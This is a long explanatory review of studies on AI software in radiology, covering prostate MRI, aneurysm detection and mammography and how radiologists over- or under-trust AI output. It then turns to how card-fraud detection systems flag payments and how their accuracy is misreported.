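The software had no such lead over the radiologists who had originally reported the scans in routine practice. On all 1,000 test exams, at the same sensitivity of 96.1%, specificity was 68.9% for the software and 69.0% for the original readings. The original radiologists knew the patient's history and could consult colleagues, so the panel's results probably understate how well radiologists do in a hospital. Saha and colleagues write that this comparison did not confirm non-inferiority. That is puzzling, because the lower confidence limit for the difference was 4 percentage points, within their margin of 5, which would usually count as non-inferior.

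The original radiologists also had an advantage because their readings helped decide which men had a biopsy. A cancer that a radiologist missed would count as a cancer only if it was found later. Otherwise, a correct flag from the software would count as a false alarm. Giganti and colleagues likewise assumed that men with a negative MRI and no biopsy had no significant cancer. In their study of 252 men scanned at six British sites, a commercial product had an AUC of 0.91 and the radiologists had an AUC of 0.95.

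*Diagnostic performance of a fully automated AI algorithm for lesion detection* tested another commercial product on scans from 272 men, using biopsies as the reference. When PI-RADS 3 or more counted as positive, the software classified 70% of the men correctly and human readers 52%. The product and patients differed from those in the British study, so the reference standard may not explain the contrast between the results. The readers' top score was more reliable than the software's, however. Of the men who received it from readers, 92% had significant cancer, compared with 74% of those who received it from the software.

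In October 2026, Saha and colleagues published SCARLET-1, a study of a successor to the PI-CAI system. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI and Unassisted Radiologist* (Hall, 2026) reports that they trained the successor on 18,471 scans and tested it on three outside groups. The AUC was 0.86 in 476 men with suspected cancer, 0.89 in a screening group of 1,108 men, and 0.84 in another screening group of 390 men.

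A threshold chosen for high specificity had very different effects in the two screening groups. In the larger one, the software found about 26% more high-grade cancers than radiologists had, but would have more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In the smaller one, it would have cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% while finding a similar number of significant cancers. The local radiologists may explain some of the difference, since the same threshold would add biopsies where radiologists refer few men and reduce them where they refer many. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the published threshold alone whether its own patients would have more or fewer biopsies.

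The software's accuracy also varied between sites. *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUC below 0.80 at 7 of 25 sites and at least 0.90 at 8. Some of this spread may be chance, because a single site may contribute only a few cancers. But the AUC also fell from 0.88 on the best scans to 0.78 on degraded ones, while age, ethnicity and other patient characteristics made little difference.

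### Readers with the software beside them

The radiologists in these comparisons never saw the software's output. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, however, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) gave the PI-CAI system to 61 readers from 17 countries. The test set covered 360 men, of whom 122 had significant cancer, again according to tissue samples or at least three years of follow-up. Each reader assessed 60 of the exams once with AI and once without, four weeks apart.

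With AI, readers saw a map of suspected lesions and a score from 1 to 10. The score is a rank, not a probability. A 10 means the exam would fall in the most suspicious tenth of a comparison group.

AI assistance raised the readers' AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. With AI, the average reader found about three more of the 122 cancers and had about ten fewer false positives. Readers changed their score in a third of their assessments, and in 17% the change moved the man's result from negative to positive or the reverse. Among men scored 1 or 2, the share with significant cancer fell from 6% to 3%. The number of insignificant cancers found stayed at about 35.

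The software alone had an AUC of 0.947, so readers gained only about half of what they could have gained by adopting its ranking. AI raised the AUC of non-experts by 0.053, compared with 0.018 for experts, and non-experts with AI had a higher AUC than experts without it. But even with AI, non-experts had lower specificity than unassisted experts. Twilt and colleagues think non-experts may follow the software's suggestions but often keep their own mistaken findings because they are afraid of missing a cancer.

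This looks like automation neglect, which means giving the software's output less weight than it deserves. It is less certain how much weight the output deserves in other hospitals, because three of the four hospitals in the test had also supplied the training data, and the researchers had left out scans with severe artefacts. The same caution may be sensible with blurred images from an unfamiliar scanner.

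Two smaller studies were less encouraging. *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* compared readings with and without AI for 127 men, 53 of whom had significant cancer. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2026) had six readers assess 100 patients with and without a commercial AI product. In all the figures below, a PI-RADS score of 3 or more counts as positive.

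| Study | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Specificity without AI | Specificity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twilt and colleagues | 94.3% | 96.8% | 46.7% | 50.1% |
| *Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI in prostate cancer* | 90.2% | 84.5% | 59.7% | 67.8% |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues | 89% | 87% | 73% | 73% |

In the study of 127 men, readers with AI raised fewer false alarms but missed more cancers, an average of 8.2 per reader instead of 5.2. Most of the change came from less experienced readers, whose misses rose from 5 to 9, while the experts' results hardly changed. A hospital that bought the software to catch more cancers would have caught fewer, though the drop in false alarms could still justify using it, depending on how much worse a missed cancer is than an unnecessary biopsy.

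Ponsiglione and colleagues found that AI had almost no effect on accuracy. The AUC was 0.87 with AI and 0.86 without it. Residents changed 19 scores, radiologists with moderate experience changed 9, and experts changed 7.

These results suggest that less experienced readers follow the software more. They improved the most in Twilt and colleagues' test, where the software ranked patients very well, but their cancer detection fell the most in the study of 127 men. A finding that one AI product helps less experienced readers therefore does not show that another will.

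Because the software beat the readers it was assisting, researchers have also considered letting it decide some cases alone. *Evaluating an AI-driven Triaging Workflow for MRI-based Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* simulates this approach on stored scans, with the software handling only the exams it scores with high confidence.

### False marks on brain scans

Unlike these prostate studies, an experiment with brain scans deliberately showed readers wrong output. It concerned cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. MR angiography, a type of MRI that shows blood vessels, can reveal aneurysms, and software can detect them in the images. Only about 2% of people have one, so in ordinary use even accurate software can produce more false marks than true ones.

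Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, chose 20 scans from a Munich practice that uses the commercial program mdbrain. In ten, the program had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm. In the other ten, all its marks were correct. Two senior neuroradiologists, who agreed on every case, supplied the reference standard. Nine readers assessed each scan twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. They did not know what the study was testing, and when they had the marks, they looked at them before the original images.

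Three of the readers were residents with no more than a year of neuroradiology. They rated 19 of 30 falsely marked places as certainly normal without the software, but only 7 with it. With the software, they also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false marks, compared with 9 without it, but they did not recommend more of the invasive X-ray examinations, which can cause complications. Board-certified radiologists rated 18 of 30 places as certainly normal without the software and 14 with it, a difference that could be chance. The three most experienced readers rated 19 places as certainly normal both with and without the software.

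The same residents also gained most from the correct marks. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although the fall was not statistically significant. Half of the scans were chosen because they had false marks, and more than half of the patients had an aneurysm, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold in a clinic. If they did hold among 1,000 people, 2% of whom had an aneurysm, residents would find about six more aneurysms and wrongly suspect about 150 more people. They would wrongly suspect fewer people if the software marked fewer normal scans than it did in the experiment.

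The experiment is less informative about misses, because the researchers did not select scans on which the software had overlooked an aneurysm. This matters because many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it for high sensitivity, so they worried little about what it might miss. All the groups also read faster with the software, taking 136 seconds per scan on average instead of 179. They may have saved some of that time by looking less carefully at unmarked vessels, but these scans could not reveal whether they did.

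An earlier reader study of the same program, *Impact of an AI software on the diagnostic performance and reading time*, found no significant effect on any individual reader's accuracy, but the physicians as a group found more aneurysms and made fewer false positive findings with the software. It did not speed up every reader; the general radiologist took 64 seconds per scan with it and 55 without it.

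### Evidence from patient care

Both aneurysm studies tested readers on stored scans. For prostate MRI, the review *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* describes large multicentre validation studies as the strongest evidence so far, and these also measure accuracy. A few researchers have started to test software on patients as they arrive.

*Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* describes a program called ProAI. In a test with nine clinicians, it raised accuracy from 80% to 86%. The researchers then used it on 1,978 consecutive exams in routine work. Its AUC was 0.92, close to the 0.93 in earlier outside tests, and radiologists' workload was 32% lower. These results are better evidence that the program works in practice than a test on stored scans, but accuracy and workload don't measure whether the men had fewer needless biopsies or whether doctors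 treated dangerous cancers sooner.

An international trial, PARADIGM, is due to start recruiting in October 2026. Ng, Asif and colleagues, in *AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, say it will provide the first prospective Level 1 evidence, the highest grade in common rankings of medical evidence, on how accurately AI detects significant prostate cancer on MRI. They plan to include 500 men over 18 months. A radiologist and the software will assess every scan independently. The radiologist will then review the software's findings and write a merged report. Doctors will take tissue from suspicious areas found by either the radiologist or the software.

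This design removes much of the advantage that radiologists had in the studies of stored scans, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer that only the software found. Some may remain, since the radiologist can overrule the software's findings for safety. Because every man gets both readings, PARADIGM can compare how many significant cancers each method finds but cannot show whether patients fare better when their doctors use AI. To learn that, researchers would have to randomly assign men to readings with or without the software, as MASAI did with women, and follow both groups.

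## What happens to radiologists' judgement when they see the AI's answer?

Such a trial would reveal little about how a radiologist combines the software's answer with her own reading, because the two agree on most scans. To study this, researchers focus on scans they know the software got wrong. They have found both automation bias (too much trust in the software) and automation neglect (too little). Five radiology societies warn of both in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, which calls the tendency to reject a program's information "algorithmic aversion".

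### Wrong answers planted among right ones

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

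| Readers | Number | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They still gave the right category to only five or six of the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong one, while the inexperienced readers got two or three right. Experience helped most clearly when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, the inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, and the very experienced readers averaged 1.2.

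These falls in accuracy are larger than the harm done by the wrong suggestions. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares correct suggestions with wrong ones and cannot show how the radiologists would have done on their own. If they would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly unaided, for example, part of the gap would come from correct suggestions helping them. The scoring also counted a rating as wrong even if it was only one category off.

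The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The results also depend on how many of the suggestions are wrong. With 30% wrong, the inexperienced readers' overall accuracy on the 40 mammograms was about 62%. If only 5% had been wrong and the readers had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 77%. But they might trust a more accurate system more, and so be more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

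### Cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used a real AI product and the errors it actually made. Ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then assessed the same mammograms six weeks later with software from the company Lunit, which marks any region scoring 10 or more out of 100. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy exams.

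On the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers found to five or six. On the healthy exams with false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, or from three exams cleared to five or six.

Oddly, false marks helped readers clear healthy women. These exams were hard to begin with, since the readers had wrongly suspected most of them without AI. Each mark also came with a score, and a low score may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. A reader who takes 35 out of 100 to mean "probably harmless" will recall fewer women, which would explain both the increase in missed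 cancers and the drop in false alarms.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that incorrect AI output also changed how readers' eyes moved. When they assessed cancers that the software had missed, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. On falsely marked exams, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Correct output had no such effect. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, argues from the eye-tracking data in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that readers missed cancers because they searched less. That may explain some of the missed cancers, but the rate of fixations fell by only about 6%, while sensitivity fell by almost half. Much of the drop in sensitivity probably came from how readers judged what they had looked at.

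This was a pilot study with 14 missed cancers, one product and readers who had little experience using AI. The unaided reading always came first, so the order may have contributed to the differences.

A larger test of the same company's software, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), supports the same conclusion. Radiologists assessed 758 Swedish screening exams, half from women with cancer, by double reading and consensus discussion, first without AI and then with it. With AI, their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The software alone, at a threshold set for ordinary screening, had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%, so the radiologists had moved about halfway to its sensitivity and about two-thirds of the way to its specificity. They found 16 cancers with AI that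 they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it.

Nearly all the changes to individual readings were from suspicious to normal. In one reading position, 66 exams changed from suspicious to normal and two changed the other way. In the other position, 102 changed to normal and four to suspicious. Of the 168 exams downgraded to normal, 57 contained a cancer. Readers were most likely to downgrade an exam when the signs were weak, such as a slight distortion of the tissue, and least likely when they had rated it as highly suspicious. Only three radiologists took part, so the size of the shift may be particular to them.

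Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this shift towards the software's balance of errors from an increase in mistakes caused by following wrong output. The shift could be useful if a screening programme chose the software's threshold well, because it would make radiologists' judgements more alike. But a programme that chose a high threshold to reduce false alarms might also make its radiologists less willing to recall women.

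### Radiologists who underused better predictions

In the largest experiment, radiologists underused the software. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professionals to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw the X-rays either alone or with the software's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists never saw the same patient twice, while others read the same patients' X-rays with and without AI, either at least two weeks apart or always without AI first. The researchers found no sign that the order affected diagnostic quality.

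On the two main groups of findings, the software had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. They had seen its results in earlier research and 50 examples of its output, and few thought it inaccurate. When they saw the software's estimates, the average gap between those and their own shrank by 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the software lacked, reduced their average error by 4%.

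The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with AI when the software gave a disease a very low probability, and worse when the probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who uses information correctly should not do worse with AI, because she can always ignore a prediction that adds nothing.

To explain it, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with a person who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Their model can be written as:

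log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is expressed as a likelihood ratio, the number by which its prediction should multiply the odds of disease. In the model, b is the weight a radiologist gives the AI's prediction and d is the weight they give their own reading. An ideal reader has b = d = 1. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, and automation neglect means that b is smaller. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI's prediction about a quarter of the weight they should have and their own reading nearly full weight.

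Underweighting the AI's prediction would do no harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still does at least as well as without AI. The harm comes from a second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologist and the software look at the same X-ray, so the software's prediction partly repeats what she already knows. An ideal reader would count only the new information in it, but the radiologists behaved as if the prediction were independent of their own assessment.

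This can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%. The software, analysing the same shadow, puts it at 30%, so she should probably become less sure. If 40% of past patients with this pair of estimates had the disease, she should lower her estimate from 50% to 40%.

If she treats the software as independent, however, she compares its 30% with the base rate of 10% and takes it as evidence for the disease. In odds, 30% is about 0.43 and 10% is about 0.11, so the prediction seems to multiply the odds by 3.9. At full weight, she would move from 50% to 79%. At a weight of 0.26, the multiplier falls to 1.4 and she ends at 59%. Underweighting makes her error smaller, but she is still further from 40% than before she saw the prediction. If she had understood the overlap and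 only underweighted the software, she would have ended at about 47%.

The experiment showed the same pattern. When the software gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists' own estimates rose on average, whereas an ideal reader's would have fallen. According to the model, treating the software's answer as independent of their own judgement would move radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and accuracy did fall in those. Accuracy rose in the 25.1% where the model predicted an improvement. It fell slightly in the remaining 52.4%, where radiologists would move in the right direction but perhaps too far. Overall, the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

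The weights come from the 68 radiologists who read the same patients with and without AI, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The estimate of b also depends on the version of the model. A version that assumed radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted the data less well and gave an estimate of 0.53. That is still well below 1, so the evidence for underweighting is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

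Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case for one finding, a cloudy area in the lung, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10. If a miss costs less than $100, the software should decide almost every case alone. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the prediction with their own reading perfectly, then at $10,000 per miss the software would decide 21% of cases alone and radiologists would decide the rest with its prediction. The case for having either the software or a radiologist decide, rather than both together, therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining information, which training might reduce. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read as they did in the experiment, even after learning that the software had already taken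 the easy cases.

### How the same reader can trust software too little and too much

These radiologists seem to have little in common with those who followed planted errors, partly because the studies measured different things. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average weight radiologists gave the AI's answer across all kinds of cases. The mammography experiments focused on cases where the software was wrong, and in those cases giving its answer any weight pulls a radiologist away from the correct one.

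Suppose a reader thinks a mammogram has an 8% chance of showing cancer and recalls any woman whose chance is above 5%. The software leaves 10% of cancers and 95% of healthy exams unmarked, so the absence of a mark should cut the odds of cancer to about a tenth of what they were. If the reader gives her own view full weight but the missing mark a weight of only 0.26, her estimate falls to 4.6% and she does not recall the woman. The reader gave the missing mark far less weight than it deserves on average, but it still changed her decision, and if the woman has cancer, the reader missed it because of the AI.

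Anyone who uses the software sensibly will lose some accuracy on the cases it gets wrong. This loss is evidence of bias only if readers give the output more weight than its reliability warrants. In Taib and colleagues' test set, 14 of the 20 exams with negative software results had cancer, so a negative result was no reason for reassurance, but the readers had no way of knowing this. In ordinary screening, as in the German study PRAIM, negative results are nearly always right.

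The form of the AI's answer may also matter. The chest X-ray radiologists received a probability and had to give one of their own, so they had reason to weigh the two, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' readers received a finished category that they could simply accept. Heatmaps, which colour the areas of an image that most influenced the software, do not reliably prevent this. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which readers who could see heatmaps still made a biased decision in about one in five manipulated cases.

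Agarwal and colleagues' model leaves out one kind of automation bias. If a radiologist searches a breast less carefully because the AI hasn't marked it, her own opinion becomes less accurate before she combines it with the AI's. The model assumes that she reads the image as well with AI as without it, apart from random variation. The radiologists in the study did take about 4% longer with AI, but they could still have searched unmarked breasts less carefully.

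Experience seems to protect readers better against false marks than against missing ones. False marks did not sway the very experienced readers in Kim and colleagues' study of brain scans, and Taib and colleagues' readers also coped well with them. An expert can examine and reject a false mark, but when a mark is missing, she has to decide for herself to keep looking.

### People miss more of what they rarely see

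Even without software, people tend to search less thoroughly when there is seldom anything to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts laboratory experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. One explanation, described in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find a target stop searching sooner, so they never look at some of the targets they miss. They also become less willing to call a doubtful image positive.

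Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in a clinic miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. About 1% of the exams read in that period contained cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 inserted cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that a colleague had missed in the clinic.

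The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole effect. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. They also cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which rarity did not change radiologists' AUC. In that case, the radiologists could tell cancers from healthy exams just as well but demanded stronger signs before calling an exam abnormal.

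The Swedish exams that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used show a similar contrast. The radiologists who first read them in routine screening had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 98%. The study radiologists, reading a set that was half cancers, had a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 67% without AI. The two groups were different people, and the original readers had the advantage of knowing about symptoms and earlier biopsies.

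Test sets with many cancers may therefore give a misleading estimate of AI's effect. Two-thirds of the exams in Taib and colleagues' set had cancer, so their unaided readers were probably more alert than on an ordinary working day. In a clinic, the fall might start below 71% and be smaller. It might also be larger, because people have more reason to relax with software that is right almost every day than with an unfamiliar program in an experiment.

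Software that sorts exams also changes how common cancer is in each pile. Among the German control exams that the software classed as normal, radiologists found about one cancer in 4,300, compared with about one in 170 in the whole control group. A radiologist who knows that an exam comes from this pile has good reason to expect no cancer, and the low-prevalence effect would lead her to miss more of the few cancers in it. The effect should reverse in the high-risk pile, where Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to find more cancers. This could explain some of the gain in MASAI, where radiologists knew which exams had the top score.

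### Lost cancers and better totals

Suppose the software misses 10 of 100 cancers, and a radiologist working alone finds 85% of the 90 it catches. If her errors were independent of the software's, she would also find 85% of the 10 it misses, leaving one or two undetected.

Cancers that the software misses are often difficult for people too. Taib and colleagues' readers found 71% of such cancers without AI but only 39% with it, because they had already seen that the software found nothing. At those rates, a radiologist would find about seven of the ten cancers the software missed without AI, and about four with it.

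Whether she finds more cancers overall depends on the other 90. Working alone, she finds about 76 of them, plus seven of the ten that the software misses, for a total of 84 after rounding. Suppose the software's marks raise her sensitivity on the 90 from 85% to 95%. She then finds about 86 of them and four of the ten, for a total of 89 after rounding. That is nine more of the 90 and three fewer of the ten than she would find alone.

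Whether the software helps the radiologist find more cancers overall depends partly on how many it misses. If it misses ten of 100 cancers, its marks have to raise her sensitivity on the other 90 by about four percentage points to make up for her lower sensitivity on the ten. If it misses 30, the required gain on the other 70 is about 14 points. Taib and colleagues' set was closer to the second case. The software missed 14 of its 40 cancers because the researchers had deliberately included many of the software's errors.

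This explains how AI can mislead radiologists on single mammograms even though MASAI and PRAIM report more cancers found in total. The same explanation applies to a prospective study published a week after the eye-tracking results. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that AI raised general radiologists' detection rate to a level similar to that of breast specialists. The choice of cases accounts for much of the contrast between the two studies, which Pesapane attributes to the human reader. The prospective study counted cancers whether or not the software had marked them, while the 39% comes only from cancers the software had missed.

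Shifting attention from unmarked tissue to suspicious areas can also help readers. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), an earlier eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, found that readers with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that their AUC rose by 4%, with no significant change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. This shift makes the search more efficient if the software has marked the right place, but if the cancer is elsewhere, readers spend less time looking at the area that contains it.

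In the example above, the detection rate would rise despite this loss, so a screening programme would not notice the loss from that rate. It would have to follow women until the next screening round, find those with interval cancers, and check whether the software had left their mammograms unmarked. To tell which of these cancers a radiologist would have found without the software, it would also need other radiologists to read the same mammograms without AI.

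## How are fraudulent payments flagged, and how accurate are the flags?

A bank usually learns of a missed fraud within weeks, because the cardholder notices a payment she didn't make, whereas a screening programme may take two years to learn of a missed cancer. It is harder for the bank to tell whether it was right to refuse a payment, since a refused payment leads to no complaint of theft and often leaves no sign of whether the customer was honest. Fraud is also rarer among payments than breast cancer is among people screened for it, and the bank has a fraction of a second to judge each payment.

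Global losses from card fraud passed $34 billion in 2023, according to the Nilson Report, a trade newsletter cited in *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Baisholan, Dietz and colleagues, 2025). Cards issued in the United States accounted for about a quarter of the payment volume but 42% of the losses. These totals cover only the frauds that succeeded, so they don't measure how much fraud the banks stopped or how many legitimate payments they blocked in doing so.

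### The route of one payment

The Fraud Detection Handbook describes five layers of checks on a card payment. First, the terminal checks the PIN, the number of attempts, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is active. The second layer applies blocking rules that investigators write by hand. A rule might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website, for example. These rules use only the payment's own details and run in milliseconds. They need a very low false positive rate because every match blocks a payment.

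In the Handbook's scheme, a payment that passes both layers goes through. The later layers check it for fraud shortly afterwards, so that the bank can block the card before a thief uses it again. Scoring rules compare the payment with the card's history. For example, a rule might give a score of 0.95 if the previous payment was made on another continent less than an hour earlier. The learned model scores the payment using the same information, but it can combine many weak signals, including some that no investigator has thought of. Investigators then examine the alerts. When they confirm a fraud, they usually check the card's other recent payments too, so one alert can produce several labelled cases.

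Some newer systems use a model to score a payment before deciding whether to stop it. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe such a system at their employer, the payments company Ant International. The system must decide in less than 250 milliseconds. Fetching the customer's history takes 50 to 60 milliseconds, and computing the score takes 47 on average. The software then combines the score with the current rules and a limit on the share of payments it may stop. People can't act that quickly, so an analyst can only review the decision afterwards or while the payment is on hold.

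*Reducing false positives in bank anti-fraud systems based on rule induction* (Vorobyev and Krivitskaya, 2022) describes a large bank in Eastern Europe where a model's scores feed into rules, which the software checks in order of priority. A rule can block a payment or clear it, in which case the software skips the remaining rules. Analysts still maintain these rules by hand because they can respond to a new kind of fraud within hours, whereas a model needs a large set of new labelled cases.

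### From decision trees to whole payment histories

A payment record contains many details besides the amount and date. *Solving the false positives problem in fraud prediction using automated feature engineering* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) used records from the Spanish bank BBVA that needed a 59-page dictionary to explain. The records included the merchant's type and country, how the terminal had read the card, and whether the customer was present.

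These details reveal little about what is normal for a particular customer, so Wedge and colleagues used software that builds features from the card's history by chaining simple operations. For example, it might take the hour of each past payment and then average those hours to estimate when the customer usually shops. A payment at 3 a.m. then stands out on a card normally used at lunchtime.

Most fraud models use such features in decision trees. A tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount is over five times the card's average, and each path of answers leads to a probability of fraud. A random forest averages many trees, each built from a different random sample of payments. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting some of the remaining errors. Baisholan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, 32 of which used groups of trees like these. Trees are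 fast and work well with mixed kinds of data, but they can use only the parts of the history that someone has turned into a feature.

Sequence networks instead process a card's payments in order and update a running summary after each one. The order can matter because a restaurant bill in Lisbon is less surprising a week after the customer bought a flight there. A transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, can compare a payment directly with any earlier one without relying on a running summary.

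In 2025 and 2026, several payment companies published large transformers that learn customers' general behaviour as well as fraud. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model trained on about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders. The model learns to predict the merchant, place and amount of each customer's next payment. *TransactionGPT* (2025) describes another Visa model that predicts future payments. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the British financial company Revolut, trained to fill in hidden parts of customers' records. The data covered 26 million users and included activity in the company's app as well as payments. Ant's model also uses links between users, because a customer with an ordinary history may be paying from a device or network address connected with fraud.

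This general training needs no fraud labels, which are scarce. At AlipayHK, Ant's payment service in Hong Kong, the training data contained only 732 labelled frauds. Han and colleagues found that, on two groups of merchants, their model with general training and a quarter of the labels did better than the same network with all the labels and no general training.

The only available figures on how well these models work in practice come from the companies themselves. Ant's are the most informative because its test was live and randomised. In the first stage, from June to early August 2026, three systems scored payments without stopping any. The researchers later checked what share of the risky payments were in each system's highest-scoring 0.5%. The share was 7.4% for boosted trees, 16.5% for a network that did not use payment sequences, and 29.8% for the new model. In the second stage, each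 system could stop 0.5% of payments. The value of chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) was 26% to 28% lower with the new model than with the trees. Ant's headline figure of 37.88% lower losses pools results from several payment businesses.

Even the best of the three left about 70% of the risky payments unflagged, and most of its flags may have been wrong. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, flagging 0.5% of payments produces five flags per 1,000, which at a sensitivity of 29.8% would contain 0.3 frauds on average. PPV would then be about 6%, compared with 1.5% for the trees.

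The other companies published only relative gains. Yeh and colleagues report that their model was 111% better than Visa's existing system at detecting abnormal payments, while versions built on older sequence networks were 40% and 44% better. They measured these gains on past payments with an undisclosed in-house metric. Ostroukhov and colleagues withheld absolute figures as "commercially sensitive". The payments company Stripe announced in 2025 that a new model had raised its detection rate for one type of attack on large businesses by 64%. This could be a rise from 10% to about 16% or from 60% to 98%, and the figure doesn't measure false alarms.

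### 99.83% accurate without catching a fraud

Academic researchers publish absolute figures, but these can mislead too. The most popular public dataset contains 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. A program that flagged nothing would be right about the other 284,315, so it would have 99.83% accuracy and zero sensitivity. Accuracy is almost useless when fraud is this rare, yet 39 of the 44 studies in Baisholan and colleagues' review reported it.

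Nearly half of the studies reported the AUC, the ranking measure used for MRI software. The AUC does not account for how rare fraud is, so a model with an excellent AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. A curve of PPV against sensitivity shows this problem directly, but only five of the studies reported the area under that curve.

These 44 studies were among the more careful ones, as Baisholan and colleagues assessed 663 papers in full and rejected 619, for reasons that included poor reporting and changes to the proportion of frauds in the data. Researchers often remove honest payments, or add copied or artificial frauds, until the two classes are closer in size. This can help a model learn, but doing it to the test data makes the results look far too good. If a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, 99% of its flags are right in a test set that is half fraud,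 but only 12% are right at the public dataset's real proportions. If researchers copy frauds before they separate the training cases from the test cases, the same fraud can also end up in both, which inflates the results because the model is tested on a case it has already seen.

Tests on data with the original proportion of frauds confirm that most flags are wrong. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a manuscript not yet peer-reviewed, tested four models on the public dataset, with thresholds chosen to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%. The models caught 79% to 83% of the frauds, but the highest PPV was 19%, so at least 81% of each model's alerts were false. Of the 44 reviewed studies, 32 used this same dataset, so much of the published research gives little evidence of how the methods would perform at another bank.

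### Two rates with the same name

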